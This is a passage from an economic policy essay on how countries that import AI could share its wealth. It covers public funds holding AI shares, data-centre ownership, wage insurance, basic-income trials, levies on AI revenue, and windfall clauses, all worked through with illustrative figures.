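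Even this fund would replace only a small part of American wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, and a 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about 3% of that. The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, which would probably fall if a public commission took half the votes. Developers that lose money have no profit to distribute, so the fund would have to sell some of its shares to make the payments.

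OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. The Next Web (2026) named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, though none had agreed. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government's stake would be worth $50 billion, and a 5% dividend on it would give each American about $7 a year. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

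Neither plan is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and OpenAI's offer would probably need an act of Congress too.

Both plans are for Americans only, so the clerk in Leeds would get nothing from either. OpenAI's plan would give American households a stake, and Sanders's bill would send the payments to the American people, although he argues that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Britain could pass its own version of the Sanders bill, but it could only take shares in British companies, and half of a subsidiary that records little profit is not worth much.

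### How large a fund would have to be

To replace wages worth W with a fund that pays out a share p of its value each year, a country needs assets of

F = W/p

If wages are half of national income and the fund pays out 4% a year, replacing all wages would take a fund worth F = 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 years of national income. The IMF describes Norway's rule as a payout of around 3% a year, the long-run return Norway expects after inflation. At that rate, the fund would need to be worth 16.7 years of national income.

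No large fund comes near this. Norway's, the largest in the world, held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) ("Negative return for the oil fund in the third quarter"). Statistics Norway's *Economic and Financial Data for Norway* puts national income at about 2,900 billion kroner for the first half of 2026, so the fund is worth about 3.8 years of income at that rate. A 4% payout would provide 15% of national income. The government plans to withdraw 608 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) ("Wants to spend 608.4 billion in oil money next year"). That is about a tenth of national income.

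Norway needed 36 years and a great deal of oil to build this fund. A poor country without oil might manage to save 1% of its national income each year. If the fund grows faster than national income by a rate x, then after n years it is worth

0.01 × ((1 + x)ⁿ − 1)/x

years of income, as long as the government takes nothing out. This gives:

| How much faster the fund grows than national income | Fund after 10 years, in years of income | Fund after 25 years, in years of income | Time needed to reach 12.5 years of income |
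|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.11 | 0.32 | 165 years |
| 10% a year | 0.16 | 0.98 | 51 years |
| 20% a year | 0.26 | 4.7 | 30 years |
| 30% a year | 0.43 | 23.5 | 23 years |

The first row is roughly what to expect from ordinary investments. If income per person is $1,000, the fund is worth $320 per person after 25 years and pays each person about $13 a year.

The other rows show how a long boom in AI shares could affect the fund. At 30% a year the fund passes the target in 23 years, but a share bought at the start would by then have risen more than 400-fold relative to national income. Even a boom that strong makes little difference over ten years, because the country has not yet put much money in. If AI transforms the economy by the mid-2030s, a country that starts saving 1% now will not have a large enough fund to live off.

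A country that already owns a lot of shares is in a very different position. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* reports that the Norwegian fund had 72.1% of its money in shares in mid-2026. If the value of those shares rose a little more than fourfold relative to national income, Norway would reach the target without saving any more.

Full automation could also let a fund pay out more than 4% of its value a year. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machinery eventually earns 50% of its value each year and loses 10% to wear, a return of 40%. Since the economy grows by 18% a year, a fund that owned such machinery could pay out 22% and still grow as fast as the economy. A fund worth 2.3 years of a country's initial income could then replace wages worth half of that income. If machinery earned 30% instead of 50%, the fund would need to be worth 4.2 years of income. Norway has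 roughly enough for either case, but a poor country that had saved 1% of its income a year for 25 years, with ordinary returns, would still have far too little.

### What to buy, and at what price

A fund that started in 2026 would have to guess which companies will be profitable in 2040. Some of the most likely winners have also been closed to ordinary investors. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, and although both are preparing to sell shares to the public, their early investors have already made much of the gain.

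Investing widely reduces the risk of choosing the wrong company. *Lead, Own, Share* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025), a paper on AI and sovereign wealth funds, suggests in its abstract investing in AI developers, computing infrastructure and its suppliers. An ordinary index fund already does some of this. Prospect notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. But a fund that tracks only American shares would miss the gains if they went to Chinese developers, private firms or landowners.

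Current share prices already include much of the expected gain. Suppose investors give a developer a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 trillion and expect it to be worthless otherwise. They might pay about $1 trillion for it now, and a government that bought shares at that price would make no profit on average.

Shares in AI developers could still be worth buying as insurance, because they would pay out if AI took over most work, which is when the country would need the money. This is a better reason to own them than the hope of beating other investors. But if competition drove down developers' profits, wages could collapse while the shares were worth very little. A fund that also owned land, mines and power companies would be better protected against that.

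Buying shares as insurance against automation gets more expensive when everybody does it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour, with the income from AI labour divided in proportion to people's wealth at that moment. The households all save more beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The extra saving mostly cancels out because the total amount of AI labour in the model is fixed, so a household can gain a larger share only if others lose. Countries that bid against each other for shares in the same few developers would have a similar problem, and much of the money would go to the Americans who sold to them. Less of it would be wasted if it paid for new data centres instead.

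A government without savings could borrow to invest. If it borrowed $10 billion at 5% and its shares returned 8%, it would gain $300 million a year. If share prices halved, it would own $5 billion of shares and still owe $10 billion. Higher interest rates would make the gamble worse, except for governments that had already borrowed at a low fixed rate. Borrowing to buy shares would be reckless for most poor countries, because they usually pay far more to borrow than rich ones and the World Bank reports that many of them already face growing pressure from debt.

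A poor country would probably gain more from better schools and electricity than from a small holding of American shares. If its income is $1,000 per person, saving 1% would take $10 per person a year, enough to give two pupils the AI mathematics tutoring that worked in Ghana.

The value of a fund also swings a lot. Norway's fund lost 1,637 billion kroner in 2022 and gained 2,214 billion in 2023, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025*. NRK reported that the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 579 billion that Norway's Ministry of Finance expected to spend from it in the whole year (*The Revised National Budget*, 2026). Norway can tolerate these swings because most people there have wages. If a country drew half of its income from a fund, a 20% fall in share prices would cut national income by a tenth, unless the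 fund kept paying out the same amount and shrank faster.

### Keeping the holdings safe

Shares in American companies are subject to American law, so a foreign government can lose access to them. Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the UN froze assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011. Most countries will never face sanctions like these, but a country that depended on American shares for half of its income would find it very hard to refuse the United States anything.

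Taxes are a more likely threat to foreign shareholders. If the United States doubled its 21% corporate tax rate to make up for lost wage taxes, the profit left for shareholders out of every $100 would fall from $79 to $58. Foreign shareholders would lose over a quarter of their income, and the money would go to the American government. The Sanders bill would cost them more, because a foreign fund that owned 2% of a developer would own only 1% after the public took its half.

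The United States could also retaliate against other countries' digital taxes by taxing their investors. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries with digital services taxes and removed a tax exemption for those countries' governments. Congress dropped the measure before the bill became law. A country that taxed American AI and also owned a lot of American shares would risk a similar measure in the future.

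Governments can also misuse their own funds. American prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. Norway limits this risk by having its finance ministry set the rules for its fund and a unit of its central bank invest the money abroad. A spending rule also limits how much the government should take in a normal year, but these safeguards depend on politicians following them.

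Even honest governments disagree about how to use a fund. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes how Alaska's fund now helps pay for the state budget as well as the dividend. The dividend was more than $3,200 per person in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026, so families would find it hard to plan around.

Owning AI shares can also distort a government's other decisions. Prospect argues that a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI companies would be reluctant to regulate them, and compares this with Norway's continued support for oil drilling. In a country that imports AI, the shares would be worth more when developers charged high prices, so the finance ministry might become less keen on open-weight models that save local firms money. A government whose fund held shares in many industries would have less reason to want high AI prices, because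 most companies gain when AI gets cheaper.

### Owning data centres

A country can buy shares in foreign AI companies or invest in AI at home, and the Gulf states have done both. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. An Emirati company, G42, is building the first part, and OpenAI will be one of the users. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI. Also in May 2025, Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres and AI models.

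Most governments have much less money, so they try to attract foreign operators instead. The World Bank reports that India has promised foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, until 2047, and that Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The Bank warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries outbid each other and the public carries much of the risk while companies keep much of the return.

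Suppose a foreign company spends $4 billion on a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, makes a profit of $300 million a year and employs 150 people at $20,000 a year each. With a 25% tax on profits and a 15% tax on wages, the government would collect $75 million a year from the company and $450,000 from its staff. If it gave the company a tax holiday, it would collect only the $450,000. If it also sold the company electricity at two cents per kilowatt-hour below cost, it would lose about $17.5 million a year on the power, for a net loss of about $17 million. Even without the tax holiday, the government would collect none of the AI rent, which goes to the developer, not the data centre.

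A tax holiday is reasonable if the company would otherwise have built in another country, because the government then gives up no revenue and local firms may get construction work and faster service. That condition is less likely to hold in India than in Uzbekistan, because many operators want to be near Indian customers anyway. The length of India's holiday is also a problem, because by 2047 AI could have removed much of the tax that India collects on wages, and a shortage of computing could have made data centres extremely profitable for a few years. A holiday that ended when profits passed a certain level would attract much the same investment at less risk to the public.

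Local ownership keeps the profit in the country even if the government doesn't tax it. If a national fund paid for half of the $4 billion data centre, it would receive $150 million a year, a return of 7.5%. But it could earn a similar return on foreign shares without tying up $2 billion in one building.

Owning a data centre is more useful for security than for income. If a foreign developer doubled its prices or cut off a country's hospitals, the government could run an open-weight model on its own machines. It could also reserve computing for public services during a shortage. A few small data centres might be enough, and would cost far less than a campus built to serve customers worldwide.

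A government that owned data centres would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Gulf states needed American permission to import advanced chips, and data centre operators replace their chips every few years. A government that lost access to new chips could keep running the AI models its hospitals use for a while, but its hardware would gradually become outdated.

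## Paying and supporting workers who lose their jobs

When the law firm in Leeds replaces its clerk with AI, the help she needs depends on whether anyone else will hire her. If employers still want people, the government can retrain her, top up a lower wage or pay her a benefit while she looks for work. If machines can do every job for less than she needs to live on, she needs an income that does not depend on a job. Few governments have prepared for either case. The Windfall Trust warns in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that governments have no plan for large-scale job losses.

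### Support that assumes another job exists

Retraining teaches displaced workers skills that employers still want. Anthropic's economic policy framework for the United States (2026) describes the evidence on traditional government courses as mixed. Shorter programmes linked to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. But Lee, Soroushian and colleagues (2025) warn in *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* that the best programmes are hard to expand and need expensive support services.

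A course also takes time to pay for itself. Suppose a one-year course costs £10,000 and raises the clerk's pay by £4,000 a year. She has to work in the new job for two and a half years to cover the cost, so she breaks even three and a half years after starting the course. In Korinek and Suh's scenario in which full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. Retraining therefore stops being worthwhile well before the last jobs disappear.

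If the clerk earned £34,000 and finds care work at £24,000, wage insurance that covers half the difference pays her £5,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such schemes get people back to work and pay for themselves through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so a government should test the idea before relying on it. The cost rises as wages fall. If the care job paid only £14,000, the insurance would pay her £10,000, and if there were no job for her to take, it would pay her nothing.

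A government can instead pay firms to keep their staff. The law firm saves £15,000 a year by replacing the clerk, or £11,250 after corporation tax, so a tax credit of £11,250 would persuade it to keep her. The state would still collect about £14,000 in tax on her employment, which would leave about £2,750 after the credit. If the firm replaced her, the state would collect £3,750 in corporation tax but pay her benefits. The credit is cheaper for the state if those benefits would exceed about £1,000 a year.

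If the price of the AI service fell from £25,000 to £10,000, the credit would have to be £22,500. It would then be cheaper to let her go and pay her up to £16,000 a year. In practice the credit would stop being the cheaper option sooner, because some credits go to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. Anthropic adds that such incentives can keep unproductive firms going and attract fraud.

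Unemployment benefit gives people time to find a suitable job. Anthropic reports that extending it during the 2008–09 recession and the COVID pandemic did little to discourage Americans from looking for work. The weakness is in the funding. As AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* describes, workers and employers pay into a common fund, so job losses reduce the contributions just as claims rise. If the benefit is half the average wage and u is the unemployment rate, the contribution needed from wages is 0.5 × u/(1 − u):

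| Unemployment rate | Contribution as a share of wages |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 100% |

Wossnig simulates unemployment in a country that imports AI. Unemployment is 10–20% if enough new tasks appear to offset automation, but close to half the workforce if none do. The model cannot show which outcome is more likely. In the simulation, income tax alone leaves the government's finances weak, and the government can comfortably pay for the safety net only if it also taxes the foreign developer's economic rent.

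### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises proposals that OpenAI published in April 2026. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed a set threshold. Workers would keep their health care, pensions and access to training when they changed jobs. Firms would use some of their productivity gains to raise pay, improve benefits or shorten hours, and governments would support more jobs in care and education. A public fund and higher taxes on capital would share the gains more widely. City AM reports that OpenAI also wants wage-linked incentives for firms that retain and retrain staff.

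OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In August the company awarded $1 million in grants to 14 projects related to these ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One project will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes.

In June, Anthropic proposed different measures for different levels of unemployment:

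| Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining staff, training, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefit, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefit has run out |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for much of the workforce, new taxes, publicly funded care and community work, possibly a basic income |

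Anthropic's plan is more useful to a finance ministry because it allows for ending measures that no longer serve their purpose. If work becomes permanently scarce, Anthropic expects some of the early measures to be phased out, since they tie people's income more closely to employment. Benefits would then move from a share of each person's old wage towards the same minimum for everyone. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules apply to every firm.

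Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how much it would pay towards supporting workers who lose their jobs. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding long-term income support through taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Knight also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own and would rather give people a stake in AI's computing power or wealth.

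### What an importing country could copy

An importing country would not have the American tax base to fund these plans, so the cheapest parts would be the easiest to adopt. Making it easier to enter a licensed occupation costs the government very little. Anthropic reports that about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certification, and that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without a matching benefit to the public. Any country can also write rules in advance for when benefits will expand, but it will still need money to pay for the expansion.

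The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for those rules in a country like Malawi. A bookkeeper in Lilongwe who loses her job may start selling vegetables the next day because she cannot afford to be idle, and official statistics would count her as employed. Anthropic would also watch wages and underemployment. A government with little payroll data could run frequent household surveys of earnings, and an exporter could track foreign orders.

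Rules that slow the replacement of workers would help a law firm clerk in Leeds more than a call-centre agent in Manila. Britain can regulate a British law firm, but the Philippines cannot stop an American company from automating its own customer service.

Livelihood insurance might suit an export industry better, if employers began paying for it while the industry was still profitable. Suppose Philippine call centres paid 1% of wages into a fund for ten years. Ignoring investment returns, the fund would hold about a tenth of the industry's annual wage bill, enough to pay a fifth of the staff half their wages for one year. That would help if the industry shrank slowly, but if it collapsed, the fund could pay all the staff half their wages for only about ten weeks.

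### Basic income and free services

A universal basic income goes to people whether or not they have a job, so it can keep helping after work disappears. It is poor value early on, because if one person in ten has lost a job, about nine-tenths of the money goes to people who have not. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes basic income as expensive and possibly harmful to productivity, but potentially necessary if machines take over nearly all work.

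The paper also recommends considering a payment that rises with output. If a payment started at 3.7% of output and the government never raised the amount, it would be worth only 0.7% of output after ten years of growth at 18% a year. Linking the payment to output would prevent this, but the payment would also fall if the country's output fell.

A basic income would not necessarily slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that automate too much because each one ignores most of the customer spending it destroys. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm £10,000 but cuts sales by £12,000, spread equally across ten firms including that one. The firm loses only £1,200 in sales, so it replaces the worker, although the ten firms together are £2,000 worse off.

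A basic income does not change those amounts, because the worker receives it with or without the job. But if severance pay and wage insurance replaced half the lost income, sales would fall by only £6,000, and the firms together would gain from automating. The model covers one simple design of basic income, and its firms sell to the same workers they employ. An American company that cancels a contract in Manila loses hardly any customers, so it has even less reason to avoid automating.

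Governments can also provide health care, schooling or transport free of charge, although people would still need money for food and rent. Like a basic income, free services help people who have no prospect of a job, and automation could make them cheaper to provide. A poor country could afford AI tutoring like Ghana's, which costs about $5 a pupil, long before it could pay everyone a useful amount of cash.

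### What trials of cash payments found

The most detailed American trial of a guaranteed income gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had average household incomes of about $29,900 a year before the trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment reduced the share of recipients in the labour force by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.

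Not counting the payments, recipients' individual income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's, and their household income fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received, so families still ended up with more money. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not get better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in completed degrees. Recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

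Other American trials look more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for cash payments, goes further, concluding that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 pilots, but some of its evidence is participants' own accounts, which cannot show what would have happened without the money.

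The size of the payments may explain part of the difference. The 122 pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 each, while participants in Vivalt and colleagues' trial received $36,000 each. That trial is the better guide to the effects of a large and lasting payment, and it suggests that people would work moderately less but would not leave work in large numbers.

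The largest trial of a basic income is in rural Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, divided 295 villages at random into four groups:

| Payment to each adult | Villages |
|---|---|
| $0.75 a day for 12 years | 44 |
| $0.75 a day for two years | 80 |
| About $500 at the start | 71 |
| None | 100 |

After about two years, villages with the 12-year payment had 25% more businesses outside farming than villages without payments. Profits across all businesses, before subtracting the value of family labour, were more than 50% higher. People did less paid farm work for others and spent more time on their own businesses, mostly shops, and did not work less overall. Wages rose, and reports of depression fell substantially.

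The single $500 payment increased business activity at least as much as the 12-year payments had by then, so it is attractive for a country that wants to help people start businesses while customers still have money. The monthly payments improved mental health more, perhaps because people knew more money was coming.

None of these trials took place in an economy without work. In Texas, people who wanted a job could still look for one, so the trial measured how many chose to work less. After full automation, nobody would want to hire them, so a fall in the number of job seekers would hardly matter. The new Kenyan shops had little competition from machines, and their customers could spend both wages and cash payments. Donors paid for the Kenyan trial, so it does not show what happens when a government has to fund the scheme by taxing a shrinking economy.

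The pandemic was a closer test, because many Kenyans lost income at once. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* covers 14,474 households in the same villages. The payments reduced hunger and improved mental health, but none fully replaced lost income.

### What a levy could pay each person

The 10% levy on AI revenue in Wossnig's simulation raises revenue equal to 3.7% of output. Average income in low- and middle-income countries other than China is about $4,200 per person, so sharing that revenue equally would pay each person about $155 a year.

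This $155 is slightly more than the Kenyan trial costs per villager, which is about $130 a year, because each adult receives about $274 and adults are 47% of the population. But the Kenyan payments equal about 15% of what people in similar villages spend, while $155 is 3.7% of average income in the other example. Most things also cost more in a country with a higher average income.

The same levy would raise much less in a poorer country. If income is $1,000 per person and mental work produces a fifth of output instead of half, it would raise about 1.5% of output, or $15 per person.

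In Britain, with output of £3 trillion and about 70 million people, the levy would raise £111 billion and pay each person roughly £1,600 a year, compared with the £26,000 the clerk in Leeds used to take home. If the government paid only people who had lost their jobs, each would get about £16,000 if they made up a tenth of the population, and about £3,200 if they made up half. Giving the money only to displaced workers therefore works well early in automation but helps much less later.

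All these figures assume that the government spends the whole levy on payments. In the earlier European example, full automation cut tax revenue by an amount equal to 17% of output, so Britain might need all of the levy to keep its hospitals and schools open.

Growth would raise the payments. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, average income in the poorer countries reaches about $22,000 after 25 years, and 3.7% of that is about $800. But if most people had no wages by then, $800 would have to replace much more income than $155 does now.

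### When AI profits could fund a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, works out when income from AI could pay for a basic income without other new taxes. The payment is $1,000 a month for every American adult, which costs about 11% of output. The condition is

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ 0.11

where Θ is the share of AI capital's income that the public receives through ownership or tax, c is the share of that income lost to running costs, and R is capital's share of national output.

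Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, close to the effective American corporate tax rate, and c at 50–60%. He concludes that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation, which could happen between the late 2020s and 2052. But with those values, R would have to be between 152% and 190%. Capital cannot receive more than all of a country's output, so no amount of progress in AI would satisfy the condition at today's tax rate.

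It becomes possible if the public receives more. The table uses running costs of 50% and shows what happens if half of the income is also out of the government's reach:

| Public share of AI income | Capital's share of output needed | Share needed if half the income is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 152% | 303% |
| One third | 66% | 132% |
| Half | 44% | 88% |
| All | 22% | 44% |

If capital's share of output rose to two-thirds, a host country could meet the condition by taking a third of capital income. An importing country that could reach only half of capital income would have to take nearly half of what it could reach, even if capital received all of output.

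Nayebi allows for this by adding a factor φ, the fraction of the income that the government can reach. The left side of the condition becomes φ × Θ × (1 − c) × R. If all the income belongs to foreigners whom the government cannot tax, φ and the left side are both zero, however capable AI becomes. A source tax raises φ above zero, but revenue of 3.7% of output would pay for only about a third of this basic income.

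Nayebi finds that a basic income is easier to fund when a few firms control AI, because they earn larger profits for the public to share. But if those firms are foreign and Britain can't claim a share of their profits, more competition would help Britain, because larger profits just mean higher prices for British customers.

### Reaching people without payslips

Unemployment benefit and wage insurance depend on a record of what someone used to earn. A street trader in Lilongwe has no such record. A Honduran family would not qualify either if its only loss was the money a relative used to send from the United States. A payment to every adult avoids both problems, because the government only needs to know who people are and where to send the money.

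The International Labour Organization's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* found that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. That protection may be only a small pension or child benefit, so it does not guarantee support after losing a job.

A country first needs a register in which each adult appears once. It then has to link each person to an account, check for fraud and give people a way to correct mistakes. Mobile money makes the payments much easier. Banerjee and colleagues found that 86% of households in the area of the Kenyan trial had a phone and only 13% had a bank account. The charity GiveDirectly sends the payments by phone, and people can withdraw cash from local agents.

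Governments can build such systems quickly. A researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *‘Just money, with no strings attached’* describes a national programme that took less than a month to build and then enrolled 10 million people online in five weeks in 2020. Online enrolment probably misses some of the poorest people, so a government would also need staff to register them in person.

Rich countries also have trouble delivering benefits. Anthropic reports that outdated systems in many American states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic and issued billions of dollars in improper payments.

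### What is worth doing without full automation

A payment system is the best early investment for most countries that import AI. A government can use it after a flood, a bad harvest or a recession even if AI never takes most jobs. The register of recipients matters more than the size of the first payments, since increasing a payment is much easier than finding millions of people during a crisis.

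Employer-linked training is worthwhile too, as long as governments keep checking whether participants earn more afterwards. Wage insurance is worth testing in countries with good payroll records, and a trial with a few thousand displaced workers would be enough to learn more. Rules that extend unemployment benefit automatically would help in any deep recession.

Large subsidies for keeping staff are harder to justify before job losses are visible, because much of the money would go to firms with no plans to cut jobs. A full basic income can also wait until far fewer people earn wages. A small payment to every adult is easier to defend in a very poor country, where it can help people start businesses and the government cannot easily tell who is poor. The accounts used for these small payments could later receive much larger ones financed from abroad.

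## How AI wealth could be shared between countries

A country that imports AI can distribute only the income it can tax or already owns. Anything more would have to come from the countries where AI profits accrue, as a gift, under a binding agreement, or in exchange for something those countries want.

Paying a dollar a day to each of the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China would cost about $2 trillion a year. It would raise average income there by about 9%, and the income of someone living on $1,000 a year by over a third. Today's AI developers have far too little revenue to pay for this. The writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 at about $100 billion. Giving away 3% of that, or $3 billion, would cover the payments for about half a day.

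The profits needed to pay for it depend on how much of them the industry gave away:

| Share of profits given away | Industry profits needed to raise $2 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| 3% | $67 trillion |
| 10% | $20 trillion |
| 20% | $10 trillion |
| 50% | $4 trillion |

The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so a 3% donation would be enough only if AI profits exceeded half of world output. Even a 20% donation would require profits equal to a third of the world's white-collar wages, which the blog post *The AGI Windfall Mirage* puts at about $30 trillion a year. The post calls it a misperception that the first developer to reach AGI would capture all of that. So far, users seem to get most of the benefit. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) values the time AI saves at $2.7 trillion, far more than developers earn. In developing economies,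 nearly all of this value comes from a small group of professionals.

### Gifts that donors can take back

AI companies and their founders have already promised a lot of money to charity. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth roughly $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI held about $167 billion of OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

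Together these holdings are worth about $350 billion, enough to pay the dollar a day for nine weeks. If a fund invested them and paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $2.60 a year.

Much of this money may never reach poor countries. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes with the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledges at about $33 billion less. OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Its priorities include curing diseases, which could help poor countries a great deal but would not replace anyone's wages.

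### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise, made in advance, to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest these rates as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
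| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would give 1% of the profit in the second band and 20% in the third. This adds up to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the company's profit. Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first band when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote.

With world output at $120 trillion, a single company would need a yearly profit of about $11 trillion to owe $2 trillion. If ten companies split that profit equally, each would earn less than 1% of world output, and together they would owe less than $100 billion. Competition between developers could therefore eliminate nearly all donations even if the industry's total profit stayed the same. A clause could base its rates on the combined profit of all the companies that signed, but the amount each company owed would then depend on its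 rivals' profits.

A company might sign a promise to share profits it is unlikely to make, because the promise costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise would have cost about $650 million in 2019. By the same method, a 10% chance of owing the same amount each year, starting in ten years, would cost $170 billion. Leading developers would have been much easier to persuade to sign in 2019 than they are now.

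Companies may gain from signing a windfall clause together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between developers to release powerful AI before it is safe. In the model, companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and rarely want to withdraw later, but they have to believe that the others will keep their promises.

To make the promise enforceable, the company would sign a contract with the organisation that distributes the money. That organisation could then sue if the company didn't pay. Small payments in the 1% band would make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound. The contract would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, so moving profit within the group would not reduce what the company owed.

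O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company with profits above 1% of world output might be powerful enough to defeat or evade any lawsuit. They suggest requiring the company to pay the other side's legal fees and to share with them any AI that would help it in court. The contract also could not stop the American government from raising taxes on the same profits. And companies can change their promises before any payment is due. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its nonprofit, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

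### A dividend for everyone

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, considers the original clause too weak because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from something like a sovereign wealth fund for the whole world. The money could come from company pledges, shares owned by the fund, government taxes on the gains from AI, or large firms that automated much of their workforce. Developers would require those firms to pay into the fund as a condition of using advanced AI.

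That condition would be hard to maintain, because a developer that dropped it could take customers from those that kept it. Shares are more dependable, since their owner has a legal claim on the company even if it reports no profit. But at a payout of 4% a year, the fund would need $50 trillion of shares to pay everyone a dollar a day. This is more than thirty times what Anthropic was worth when it went public.

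The fund could start with the poorest people and include others as it grew. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and paying each of them a dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year. Pollard cites an estimate that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If all of that went to the fund, it could pay about 100 million people a dollar a day.

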